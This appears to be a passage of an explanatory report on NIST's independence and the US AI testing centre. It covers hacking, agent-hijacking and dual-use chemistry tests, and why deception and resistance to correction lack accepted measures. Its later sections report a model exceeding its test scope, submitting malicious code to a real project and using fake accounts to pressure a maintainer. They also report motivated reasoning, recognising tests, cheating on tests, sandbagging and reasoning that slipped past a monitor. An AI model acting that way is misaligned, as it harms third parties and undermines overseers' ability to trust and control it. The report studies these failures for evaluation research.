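The bureau's later safety work also counts against the pessimistic reading. In the 1960s it agreed to test brake fluids that people had complained about, and its research helped the government defeat the tyre industry in court. But it did this work under new laws or for other agencies. A law gives a director some protection, because an angry manufacturer has to blame Congress as well. After 1953 the bureau may have stopped doing work like Stratton's survey of shop scales, where it decided for itself to look for sellers who were cheating the public.

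Astin told the Senate in June 1953 that the bureau didn't want to be a regulator, and in 1964 he was still advising the department not to police industry. His experience in 1953 may have made him more reluctant to police industry, but he was also describing a long-standing view of the bureau's role.

Schooley's *Allen V. Astin* optimistically credits the staff and the scientific establishment with saving the bureau from becoming a politicised agency. Martin is more careful and calls the outcome a political and institutional victory that did not depend on the strength of the scientists' factual claims. He thinks it helped give government scientists considerable autonomy for the next seventy years. Both can be partly true, because the scientists were defending their authority over their own institutions, and few were asking for more tests of consumer goods.

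The AD-X2 affair probably sped up a withdrawal that was already likely. There is good evidence that it suppressed one publication and gave the department more control over others, but little evidence that it stopped the bureau from working on dangerous products. The powder was more or less harmless, so the dispute was about fair dealing, and a dispute over a product that was injuring people might have gone differently.

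NIST eventually resumed publishing results for named products. Its face recognition tests rank developers publicly, but the developers choose to submit their software. This resembles an exception Astin described in 1953, in which the bureau published figures for brands of soundproofing material because their makers had asked it to. Consent removes most of the political risk, but it also allows a firm that expects a bad result to decline to take part.

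### Pressure from another agency

Pressure on results can also come from inside the government and from people whose help an institute needs. Federal law makes NIST responsible for security standards for most civilian government computers and requires it to consult other agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA employs many of the country's best cryptographers, but it also spies on foreign communications, so it can benefit from a weakness in a code that other people trust.

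In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four methods for generating random numbers, which computers use to make secret keys. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. The next year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen certain constants in it could have kept a secret number that let them predict its output. NIST left it in the standard. In September 2013 newspapers reported, using documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had planted the weakness. NIST then advised people to stop using the method.

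NIST's outside advisory committee, the successor to the Visiting Committee that had supported Astin, asked a panel of experts to review how the institute developed cryptographic standards. In its July 2014 report, the committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, work more openly with outside specialists and be able to reject the NSA's advice when there was reason to. NIST's legal right to reject that advice was of limited use because the institute had too few experts to evaluate it.

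NIST removed Dual_EC_DRBG from the standard in 2015 and adopted a written procedure for developing cryptographic standards in 2016. Congress did not remove NIST's duty to consult the NSA, so the reforms depended on outsiders being able to see and challenge the work rather than on excluding the NSA.

This time the institute kept working on the subject. In 2016 it invited cryptographers around the world to propose methods that could resist attacks by future quantum computers, and in 2024 it published the first three standards that resulted. Government agencies and companies needed these standards, and the law required NIST to provide them. Nobody had a comparable need for the battery powder tests, which cost almost nothing and were easy to give up.

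The NSA's influence had nothing to do with NIST's commerce duty. If anything, companies that wanted to sell secure products abroad had a commercial reason to want a standard customers could trust. An independent safety laboratory that relied on the NSA for expertise would have faced the same pressure. The institute's place in the Commerce Department mattered more in the AD-X2 case, because it gave Weeks direct power over Astin. But Weeks also got the Post Office, which was outside his department, to suspend its fraud order.

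## What the US government's AI testing centre measures

The US government's AI testing centre is part of NIST, so it belongs to the Commerce Department, as the bureau did when Weeks forced Astin out in 1953. Its staff test how well AI systems can break into computers and whether the systems help with dangerous chemistry. They also compare Chinese systems with American ones. The centre has published much less on whether an American system might deceive its users or work worse for some people than for others.

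### Three names in three years

The centre dates from November 2023, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, spoke from the start as if it had a duty to both safety and commerce. When NIST awarded $6 million to Carnegie Mellon University for research on testing AI, she said in one statement that the department wanted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and that she hoped the money would advance American innovation.

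In June 2025 her successor, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). President Donald Trump announced the term "Super Intelligence" at the United Nations in September 2026 and signed an order a week later telling the executive branch to use it. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its documents use "SI" instead of "AI". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traces this third name to Trump's dislike of the word "artificial". The centre's duties are still much the same as those NIST described in 2025.

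The mission statement, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes these jobs:

- act as industry's main contact in the government for testing and joint research
- help companies develop voluntary standards, and write guidelines on security
- test for threats to national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons"
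- compare American systems with those of adversaries, and look for hidden malicious behaviour in the adversaries' systems
- guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments

The statement doesn't use the word "safety", but this is weak evidence of neglect, since a test of whether an AI system helps people make chemical weapons protects the public whatever officials call it. The word "demonstrable" matters more, because an institute often can't demonstrate a hazard, such as the one in the nightgown cotton, until it has a suitable test. Staff who took the wording literally would spend most of their time on hazards that somebody can already measure. A director who also had to oppose foreign regulation, which isn't measurement, might hesitate to publish a test that foreign regulators could use.

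### Seventeen tasks from the White House

Much of the centre's programme comes from America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released on 23 July 2025. The plan gave the centre seventeen tasks, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, covering security research, national security tests, competition between countries, measurement science, coordination between agencies, and voluntary standards. One of the more specific tasks is to publish tests of whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points.

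In March 2026 staff described their work to NIST's outside advisory committee. Their slides, from NIST (2026), list five focus areas for the centre:

- supporting the spread of AI throughout the US economy
- shaping international conditions to favour American AI
- tracking competition with China
- helping organisations deploy American AI securely
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Members of the public benefit from some of this, but they aren't mentioned in any of the five areas. The staff also asked the committee which other areas of AI it was interested in.

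The plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. In March 2026, NIST still listed the revision as future work. Companies that follow the framework have a reason to ask for measures of the risks it lists. Removing a subject would take away that reason, though it wouldn't itself end any measurement, because the framework isn't a test.

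NIST still holds that standards should limit harm as well as support commerce. A report it published in January 2026 listed the goals of AI standards as promoting innovation and competition, minimising harm and promoting public trust.

### A small budget and borrowed access

The EA Crux Project puts the institute's initial budget at $10 million in March 2024. That is less than twice the grant to Carnegie Mellon and less than a twentieth of PTB's annual spending. A centre of this size depends on other organisations for models, data and labour.

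AI developers sign voluntary memoranda with the centre. According to the March 2026 slides, the memoranda give the centre's staff access to models before and after release, and waive the terms of service so that staff can try to bypass the models' safeguards. The company receives the results in confidence and can use them to improve its product. Other partners, such as the testing groups METR and SecureBio, sign research agreements under which they share private tests or data.

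In 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* described them as supporting research tied to national security. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that the centre had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives. A new secretary can therefore change what the centre tests without a new law, although the companies have to agree.

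The companies get something useful in return. OpenAI said the centre's work on the security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) was already benefiting its users. This resembles the early X-ray work, in which makers and users wanted the same measurement.

### The framework that nobody has published

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that called for a framework for testing the most advanced American models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework covers the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that companies can choose whether to take part. The White House finished it by the August deadline, a few weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies, though it had ordered the work before the break-ins.

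CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. But the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, issued the refusal.

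The government has a good reason to keep test questions secret, because a developer can train a model on published questions until the score means little. It could still say which abilities it tests, how it scores them and what happens after a bad result. Without that information, another laboratory can't repeat the measurement, and outsiders can't tell whether the framework leaves out an important risk. Outsiders were able to find the weakness in the NSA's random-number method because NIST had published the standard.

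Control of the centre also seems to be moving away from the Commerce Department. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official explained that coordination with the Commerce Department had been a problem.

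If the report is right, the move makes it harder to blame the centre's choices on its place in a commerce department. It doesn't make the centre more independent. Astin's position inside a large laboratory helped him keep his job, and three officials in the White House would have less of that protection.

### How the centre tests hacking

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is one of the fullest public accounts of a hacking test. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and Kimi K3 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In July 2026, staff from UK AISI and CAISI gave the model access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines and told it to attack. The complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

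Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models at hacking averaged 28.5 steps. Nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. The result therefore shows that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly protected company, but not how it would do against a well-defended one.

The centre also combines many tests into one scale, on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten:

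$$\frac{\text{odds for model A}}{\text{odds for model B}} = 10^{(s_A - s_B)/400}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two models' scores. If model B has an even chance of solving a task and model A is 400 points ahead, A's odds of solving it are 10 to 1, or about 91%. Staff use the scale to estimate how far Chinese models are behind. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports one such estimate.

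CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. A model that lied to its users would lose points on these tests only if the lie led to a wrong answer.

### Hijacked agents and Chinese models

An AI agent that reads somebody's email may find a message with hidden instructions, such as an order to send login details to a stranger. If the agent obeys, the attacker has hijacked it. To test for this, the centre's staff built an imitation office system with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. They hide an attack in one of these, give the agent an ordinary job and record how often it carries out the attacker's task instead. They published their first experiments in January 2025, when the institute still had "safety" in its name.

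The centre used such a test in its first big report on Chinese models, which NIST summarised in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* in September 2025. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents based on leading American models. When staff used a common trick for getting past safeguards, that model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

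The centre's reports also contain commercial information. The report on DeepSeek compared what the models cost to use and counted downloads. The report on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, included the rise in Z.ai's market value from $7 billion to $65 billion. That increase is useful to someone tracking competition, but it has no bearing on whether the model is secure.

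Lutnick said the DeepSeek report made it clear that "American AI dominates". But the centre has also published results favourable to Chinese products. It found that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and said the model was probably the most capable of its kind at release. These findings are some evidence that the centre's results are independent, even though the White House chose the subject.

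Since the centre became CAISI, the reports on individual models that NIST has listed for it have been about Chinese models. This is partly because of the Action Plan and partly because Chinese models are easier to access. DeepSeek and Z.ai publish their models' weights, the files needed to run them, so the centre's staff could download GLM-5.2 and test it on their own servers without asking permission. To test most leading American models, they need the company's cooperation. The reports include American models' scores for comparison with the Chinese ones.

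### Six hundred chemistry questions

In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and synthesising molecules. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. Earlier benchmarks relied on openly harmful requests, but the answers to these questions have both good and bad uses. For example, the steps for making a valuable compound may also work for a dangerous one.

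Scale ran the benchmark on about 30 models. They typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. If the 600 questions are like a random sample of such questions, the margin of error for a score of 50% is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{600}} \approx 0.04$$

or 4 percentage points either way. The gap between the typical model and the best is therefore much too large to be luck.

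The models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question's harmful use was, and they usually answered even when they had recognised a harmful use. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship.

Sehwag said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. Accuracy on 600 questions is only indirect evidence of that. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gets 67% of the questions right on one topic and 50% on another, while a novice with a search engine gets 60% on the first and 10% on the second. Relying on the model would raise the novice's score by 7 points on the first topic and 40 on the second, even though the model is more accurate on the first. A tester therefore has to know what people can do without the model to tell which topic is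 more dangerous.

Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with. That question already excluded subjects such as fairness or the effects of chatbots on children. Fenkell said Scale could easily build similar tests for any other subject the government cared about. His company sells such tests, so he may be too optimistic. But if he is even partly right, the centre could get more benchmarks without a much larger staff, and would mainly have to decide which ones to ask for.

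The benchmark appeared 20 months after Scale and the government announced their partnership in February 2025. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them, which also means outside chemists can't check whether the questions are good.

### A draft on measuring uplift

Uplift is how much better a person can do a task with an AI system than without it. On 24 November 2026, the centre released a draft guide, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gives 22 February 2027 as the deadline for comments.

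The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. Researchers recruit a group of people, give half of them an AI system at random and set everybody the same task. The uplift is the difference between the average scores:

$$U = \bar{y}_{\text{with AI}} - \bar{y}_{\text{without AI}}$$

The people without AI serve the same purpose as the untreated batteries in the AD-X2 test, since some of them will succeed anyway.

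Such trials can be large. Suppose that 20% of people succeed without AI and 35% succeed with it. Researchers need about 135 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If AI raises the success rate only to 25%, they need about 1,090. They may also have to repeat the trial for each important new model, and companies now release these every few months. A benchmark like DualChem is much cheaper because it needs no human participants once the experts have written the questions.

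The result also depends on choices that may seem minor. The comparison group could have a search engine or only a textbook. The AI system could have its safeguards switched on, as the public gets it, or switched off. The participants could be students or trained chemists, and the task could be a written plan or real laboratory work with a harmless substitute. Each combination is a different measurand, so two laboratories could both report an uplift of 15 points and mean different things, just as French and German radiologists once meant different things by R. An accepted guide could prevent this if it led researchers to make the same choices, or at least to state them.

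Businesses can also use this kind of trial. In December 2025 NIST listed uplift studies of productivity among the centre's projects, and the Action Plan had asked for measurements of how much AI increases productivity at realistic tasks. A trial of whether accountants work faster with AI has the same basic design as a trial of whether novices get further with a dangerous procedure. As with X-rays, one quantity describes both benefit and harm, so an institute that serves both commerce and safety has two reasons to measure it well. It might still run many more trials with accountants, because those trials are cheaper and safer and their results are easier to publish.

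### Fitness for business and government use

Other parts of NIST work more on whether AI is useful. In March 2026 staff were designing pilot projects on AI in manufacturing and cybersecurity, and inviting people in health care, finance and education to discuss what was stopping them from adopting it. A NIST consortium now has six task groups and focuses on innovation and adoption. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a service that grades models in selected areas using data that only NIST can access.

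The centre also has an agreement to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other government agencies, evaluate AI systems before purchase. This is close to what the bureau did with light bulbs in 1904, and it may have a similar effect on quality if companies want government contracts.

The table lists the main things the centre has measured or plans to measure. "By" before a date means a test had taken place by then, and there may have been earlier ones.

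| Property | First official test | Who asked for it | Is the method public? | Are the results public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking of agents | January 2025 | Apparently the institute's own staff, later the White House | Partly | Yes, in part |
| Hacking ability | By September 2025 | White House | Partly, but not the August 2026 framework | For Chinese models, with American ones for comparison |
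| Refusal of harmful requests | By September 2025 | White House, for Chinese models | Partly | For Chinese models, with American ones for comparison |
| Communist Party narratives | September 2025 | White House | In outline | Yes |
| General ability and cost | By September 2025 | White House | Mostly | Yes |
| Cheating on tests | By March 2026 | Apparently the centre's own staff | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical and biological abilities | By March 2026 | White House | Mostly not | Mainly shared within government |
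| Answers to dual-use chemistry questions | October 2026 | The government chose the subject | In outline | Summary only |
| Effect on productivity | Planned in December 2025 | White House | Draft guide on uplift | Not yet |

Companies rarely appear as the source of these requests, which doesn't fit the premise that firms request measures more steadily than the people at risk do. Companies may have asked less visibly, by influencing the Action Plan before the White House released it. But consumers, workers and patients don't appear as sources either, and they had less chance of being heard in private.

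### Comparing results with other countries

In November 2024 the US institute founded an international network of government bodies that test AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists nine countries and the European Union as members. In February 2026 the network published points of agreement and open questions about automated tests. NIST said the centre took part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence.

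Members have also run three joint testing exercises. The third was on AI agents, and UK AISI listed representatives from every member except the United States. The list may be incomplete, and the American centre hasn't stopped working with other countries, since it tested Kimi K3 with the British centre in 2026. But missing an exercise like this would be a real loss. Physicists found the badly drilled hole in NPL's X-ray chamber only by comparing the chamber with Taylor's, and a list of good practices would probably not have revealed it.

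### Properties with little or no official test

Deception is the most serious omission from the table, although there are partial exceptions. The centre's staff have studied how AI agents cheat on tests to get higher scores, which may mislead people who rely on those scores. But an agent can exploit a badly written test without hiding anything, and it can deceive a user outside a test. In December 2025 NIST also listed research on whether backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves, are detectable. The mission statement mentions backdoors and covert behaviour only in connection with adversaries' systems.

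The table also has no test of whether a system lets the people in charge stop or change it. The hijacking test checks for nearly the opposite problem, an agent that wrongly obeys a stranger, so an agent could pass it and still ignore its owner. NIST has started to look at what happens after something goes wrong. In November 2026 it published a report on a workshop with more than 400 participants, announced in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The workshop covered harm from malfunctions and unintended actions as well as from attacks. The centre has also issued advice on incidents during training and testing. This work could lead to better records of failures, but it doesn't measure how likely a particular model is to fail.

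NIST has measured how the error rates of face recognition differ between groups of people. The centre hasn't published a comparable test for chatbots or agents, and the Action Plan's instructions on diversity make one less likely. The centre has counted misleading political narratives in Chinese models, so political sensitivity doesn't always make a subject too hard to measure.

A NIST programme outside the centre, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), covers how AI affects users. It gives organisations ways to evaluate the good and bad effects of the systems they use, and is probably the clearest exception to the pattern. NIST is also preparing a test for tools that detect deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound), so that courts can judge whether evidence is real. The centre itself planned field tests of which AI systems people prefer for their work, but people can prefer a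 system that is bad for them, for instance because it always agrees with them.

Work on attacks is more developed. In November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft vocabulary for attacks on AI agents and defences against them, which will help laboratories describe the same event in the same way. The other properties in this list will need agreed terms too.

### The administration's reasons and the case against them

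The administration wants more people to use American AI. When NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, announced an AI agreement with the research organisation MITRE, he said NIST aimed to remove barriers to innovation and speed up the use of American AI around the world. A hospital that doubts whether a system is secure may not buy it, so a good security test can serve both commerce and protection. Lutnick argued that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", and the security results for DeepSeek's models partly support his argument. It is also reasonable to spend a small budget on demonstrable risks. Voluntary agreements have given the centre access to unreleased models without a new law, and companies may be more open with a partner than with a regulator. A defender could add that fairness and misinformation involve political judgements, which an unelected laboratory should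 leave to others.

Critics object first to the secrecy. The Protect Democracy Project went to court for documents about a framework that is supposed to help protect the public, but didn't get the most important ones. Hendrix thinks the name "Super Intelligence" reflects Trump's wish to look dominant, and notes that official policy aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A centre that serves this policy is in an awkward position when it tests American products. Because testing is voluntary, a company can also decline it if it expects a bad result. The decision to remove references to misinformation from the guidance for American organisations was also a political judgement, and the same plan directed the centre to look for propaganda in Chinese models.

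With $10 million, it makes sense to start with hacking and weapons, where a single failure could hurt many people. But this doesn't justify keeping the method secret, and it is a poor reason to leave out subjects that a contractor could study cheaply.

### National security as a third customer

The White House's main testing framework is about hacking, and national security explains this focus better than commerce does. A centre that served only commerce would have little reason to measure how well American models can hack, since a high score may alarm the public and delay a release. The centre also leads a government task force on AI testing. Its other members come from the departments of defence, energy and homeland security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, and none comes from a consumer protection agency.

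But national security doesn't explain the studies of productivity or the meetings about barriers to adoption. The centre seems to have two influential customers, national security agencies and companies, and nearly everything in the table is useful to at least one of them. Research on cheating is useful to both because both need meaningful test scores. People who might be harmed by unequal error or an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot are not among these customers.

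NIST's double duty to commerce and safety can't by itself explain the change of mission in 2025. NIST had both duties before and after Lutnick rewrote the mission, but the administration had changed. A separate safety agency under the same president might have received similar instructions. But it probably would not have been asked to serve as industry's main contact or to oppose foreign regulation, so the centre's place in the Commerce Department may have made some of the new duties seem natural.

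The treatment of covert behaviour is harder to explain by national security. American agencies use American AI systems, and a hidden trigger or a tendency to deceive would be dangerous in those systems too, so a customer that cared only about security should want both countries' models tested. The mission statement includes such tests only for adversaries' systems, which fits a wish to promote American products better than a wish to protect their users. The centre may do confidential work beyond what its mission statement requires. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to test reliably for deception, in which case a different mission would not have produced an accepted measure by now.

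## Neglect or difficulty: why some AI safety properties have no accepted measure

The US AI centre has published no test of whether American models deceive users or resist correction, possibly because nobody with influence asked for one. The main rival explanation is that nobody yet knows how to measure these properties. If so, a larger budget would not help quickly, just as more money would not have quickly made it possible to add up a patient's X-ray doses in 1926, and a laboratory whose only duty was protection would have the same gaps.

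Hacking has a clear success condition. Testers hide a piece of data, called a flag, in a computer network and check whether the model retrieves it. Even one success shows that the model can complete the attack, as when Kimi K3 completed its simulated attack in only one of ten attempts.

A false statement may be a deception or a mistake, and the wording alone doesn't show which, so testers have to find out something about why the model produced it. One honest answer also shows very little, because the concern is how the model behaves across all the situations in which people use it. Resistance to correction raises the same problem, since a model that stops when told to in a short test might carry on during a long task.

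Even hacking scores need care. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its hacking tests, so a model may sometimes get the flag without the skill the test is meant to measure. It also found that measured ability changes when models can use more computing power. A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. But these are problems with an existing measure, and testers can work on them one at a time.

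### Whether the test captures the property

A test is valid if it measures the property in its name. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman listed questions about AI measurement that the US centre considered open, starting with validity. They wrote that in many evaluations, testers don't say precisely what they measured. For example, a developer may report a model's accuracy on mathematics problems as its ability at mathematical reasoning. They also asked how far results apply outside the test, how to tell a model's worst performance from its average, and when testers can rely on one AI system to grade another.

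All of these questions matter for deception, but the list doesn't mention it. The examples are mathematics, productivity, medical diagnosis and laboratory biology.

The centre's guidance on statistics deals with a narrower problem. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) argues that evaluators should explicitly choose a statistical model for analysing their results. Suppose an AI system attempts 100 questions ten times each, always solving the same 50 and always failing the other 50. Its score on those questions is 50%, with no uncertainty. But if the questions are a random sample of everything somebody might ask, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, and the 900 extra attempts don't reduce it. Good statistics can make a score more reliable, but they can't define the property being measured if it has no definition.

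An incident in Britain shows how much the definition matters. In July 2026 UK AISI was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on retrieving a flag from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that staff ran such tests with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that the attack caused no real-world harm.

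*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the episode in a simulation. During long jobs, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, or that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue while another program imitated the internet, or asked it direct questions about the target.

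With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in each of 25 runs. A regulator would have called the model safe based on its answers but dangerous based on its behaviour. Six of the seven models compared showed some gap between answers and behaviour, but only three showed a clear gap when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real instead of whether the attack would harm a real person.

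It is also unclear whether Mythos 5 deceived anybody about the maintainer. It often stated that the maintainer was simulated, but for bad reasons. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also have. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the attack could go ahead. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured models that finish their tasks, but they had no access to the training details.

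These transcripts contain many instances of deception if the term means producing a false statement without good reason. Deception could also mean stating something that the model has elsewhere represented as false, in which case testers need evidence from outside the statement, such as the answers to separate questions. Two careful laboratories, each using a different one of these definitions, could report very different rates from the same transcripts. The usual first step from a known danger to an accepted measure is to define the measurand, and that step is not yet complete for deception.

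### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently if something in its instructions or surroundings suggests it is being tested, whereas a steel bar is equally hard in a laboratory and in a bridge.

The British researchers built 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the incident was a fluke. Each exercise had a target that the model was allowed to attack and outsiders that it was not. The researchers ran every exercise several times and counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic makes the Mythos and Opus models, and OpenAI makes the GPT models.

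| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
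| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

The two zeros at the bottom probably have different causes. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it couldn't find a way to make the attack work, so it might well attack if the job were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was out of scope. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

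Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also noted much more often in their written reasoning that the exercise might be a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 noted this in only 2% of runs. When researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time, also much less often than the newer models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models had become safer or better at recognising tests. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reported that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about this.

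Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that treats its target as simulated may attack when it would have left a real person alone. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's output correctly described the responses it was getting as fabricated. The researchers therefore left the model out of their main analysis of the incident, though its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

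It would be a mistake to discard every result in which a model's output refers to a simulation. Mythos 5 treated its targets as simulated during the real incident, and OpenAI found similar reasoning in 0.76% of its models' work inside the company. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's output describes the situation as unreal. That seems right, but it doesn't help interpret good behaviour, which a developer would want to show a regulator.

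More realistic tests can reduce the problem. Souly (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, described scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably tell apart from real use, though that result holds only for those models. Later that month, UK AISI warned that its newer results should be interpreted cautiously because models were becoming more aware of tests. Physicists could check one X-ray chamber against another, but researchers learn about test awareness mostly from what models write, and a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

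### Thirty thousand clean runs

Suppose a test is valid and the model can't recognise it. A failure may still be too rare to show up. The $3/n$ rule for rare false matches in face recognition applies here too. It follows from the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials, which is $(1-p)^n$ if the model fails in a fraction $p$ of them. Setting that chance at 5% gives the upper limit:

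$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

Opus 5.5 attempted no attacks in 300 runs, but its true rate of attempted attacks in exercises like these could still be as high as 1%. This limit assumes the runs were independent, but they consisted of 100 exercises run three times each. If repeats of an exercise always turned out alike, there were only 100 independent trials, and the upper limit is about 3%.

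A failure rate of 1% would be alarming in ordinary use. A company that gave its agents 10,000 jobs a day could have 100 failures a day, although most jobs offer far less temptation than a hacking exercise. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need

$$n \approx \frac{3}{0.0001} = 30{,}000$$

clean trials. In December 2026 UK AISI reported a median cost of $168 for a run by one model, GPT-6.2 Astra, against its hardest simulated network. This was a test of hacking ability, so it is only a rough guide to what a long test of behaviour might cost. At that price, 30,000 trials would cost about $5 million, half the US centre's initial budget, for one property of one model. If a single failure turned up, the testers would need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

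The problem is much smaller for short tests. If asking a chatbot a question and grading its reply costs one cent, 30,000 trials cost $300. Rarity is therefore mainly an obstacle to testing agents that work for hours, including the kind that attacked the software maintainer.

Testers can save money by making failure more likely. The British researchers did this by starting each exercise with a record of failed attempts, as in the original incident. Fire researchers did something similar when they tested cigarettes on mattresses that tended to smoulder. But such tests don't give the failure rate in everyday use, because nobody knows how often everyday conditions are that difficult.

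Another way is to search records of what models have already done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests in which the company thought a model might have had internet access. The search found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, or about one for every 47,000 transcripts. Some transcripts that the search had missed contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

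Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a very low rate, but in most of those transcripts the model probably had no way of reaching a real company. In UK AISI's hacking test, where the model had internet access, Mythos 5 overstepped in about one run in five. The two rates cover somewhat different kinds of misconduct, but most of the gap between them probably comes from the choice of denominator.

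A search also depends on how many failures it catches. If it detects only a fraction $d$ of them, a clean result in $n$ transcripts supports an upper limit of about

$$p \approx \frac{3}{dn}$$

so a search that misses half of all failures needs twice as many transcripts. The harder problem is estimating $d$. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's own finding that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's incidents, because the model's written reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A failure that comes with a plausible excuse is the kind that a test for deception most needs to catch.

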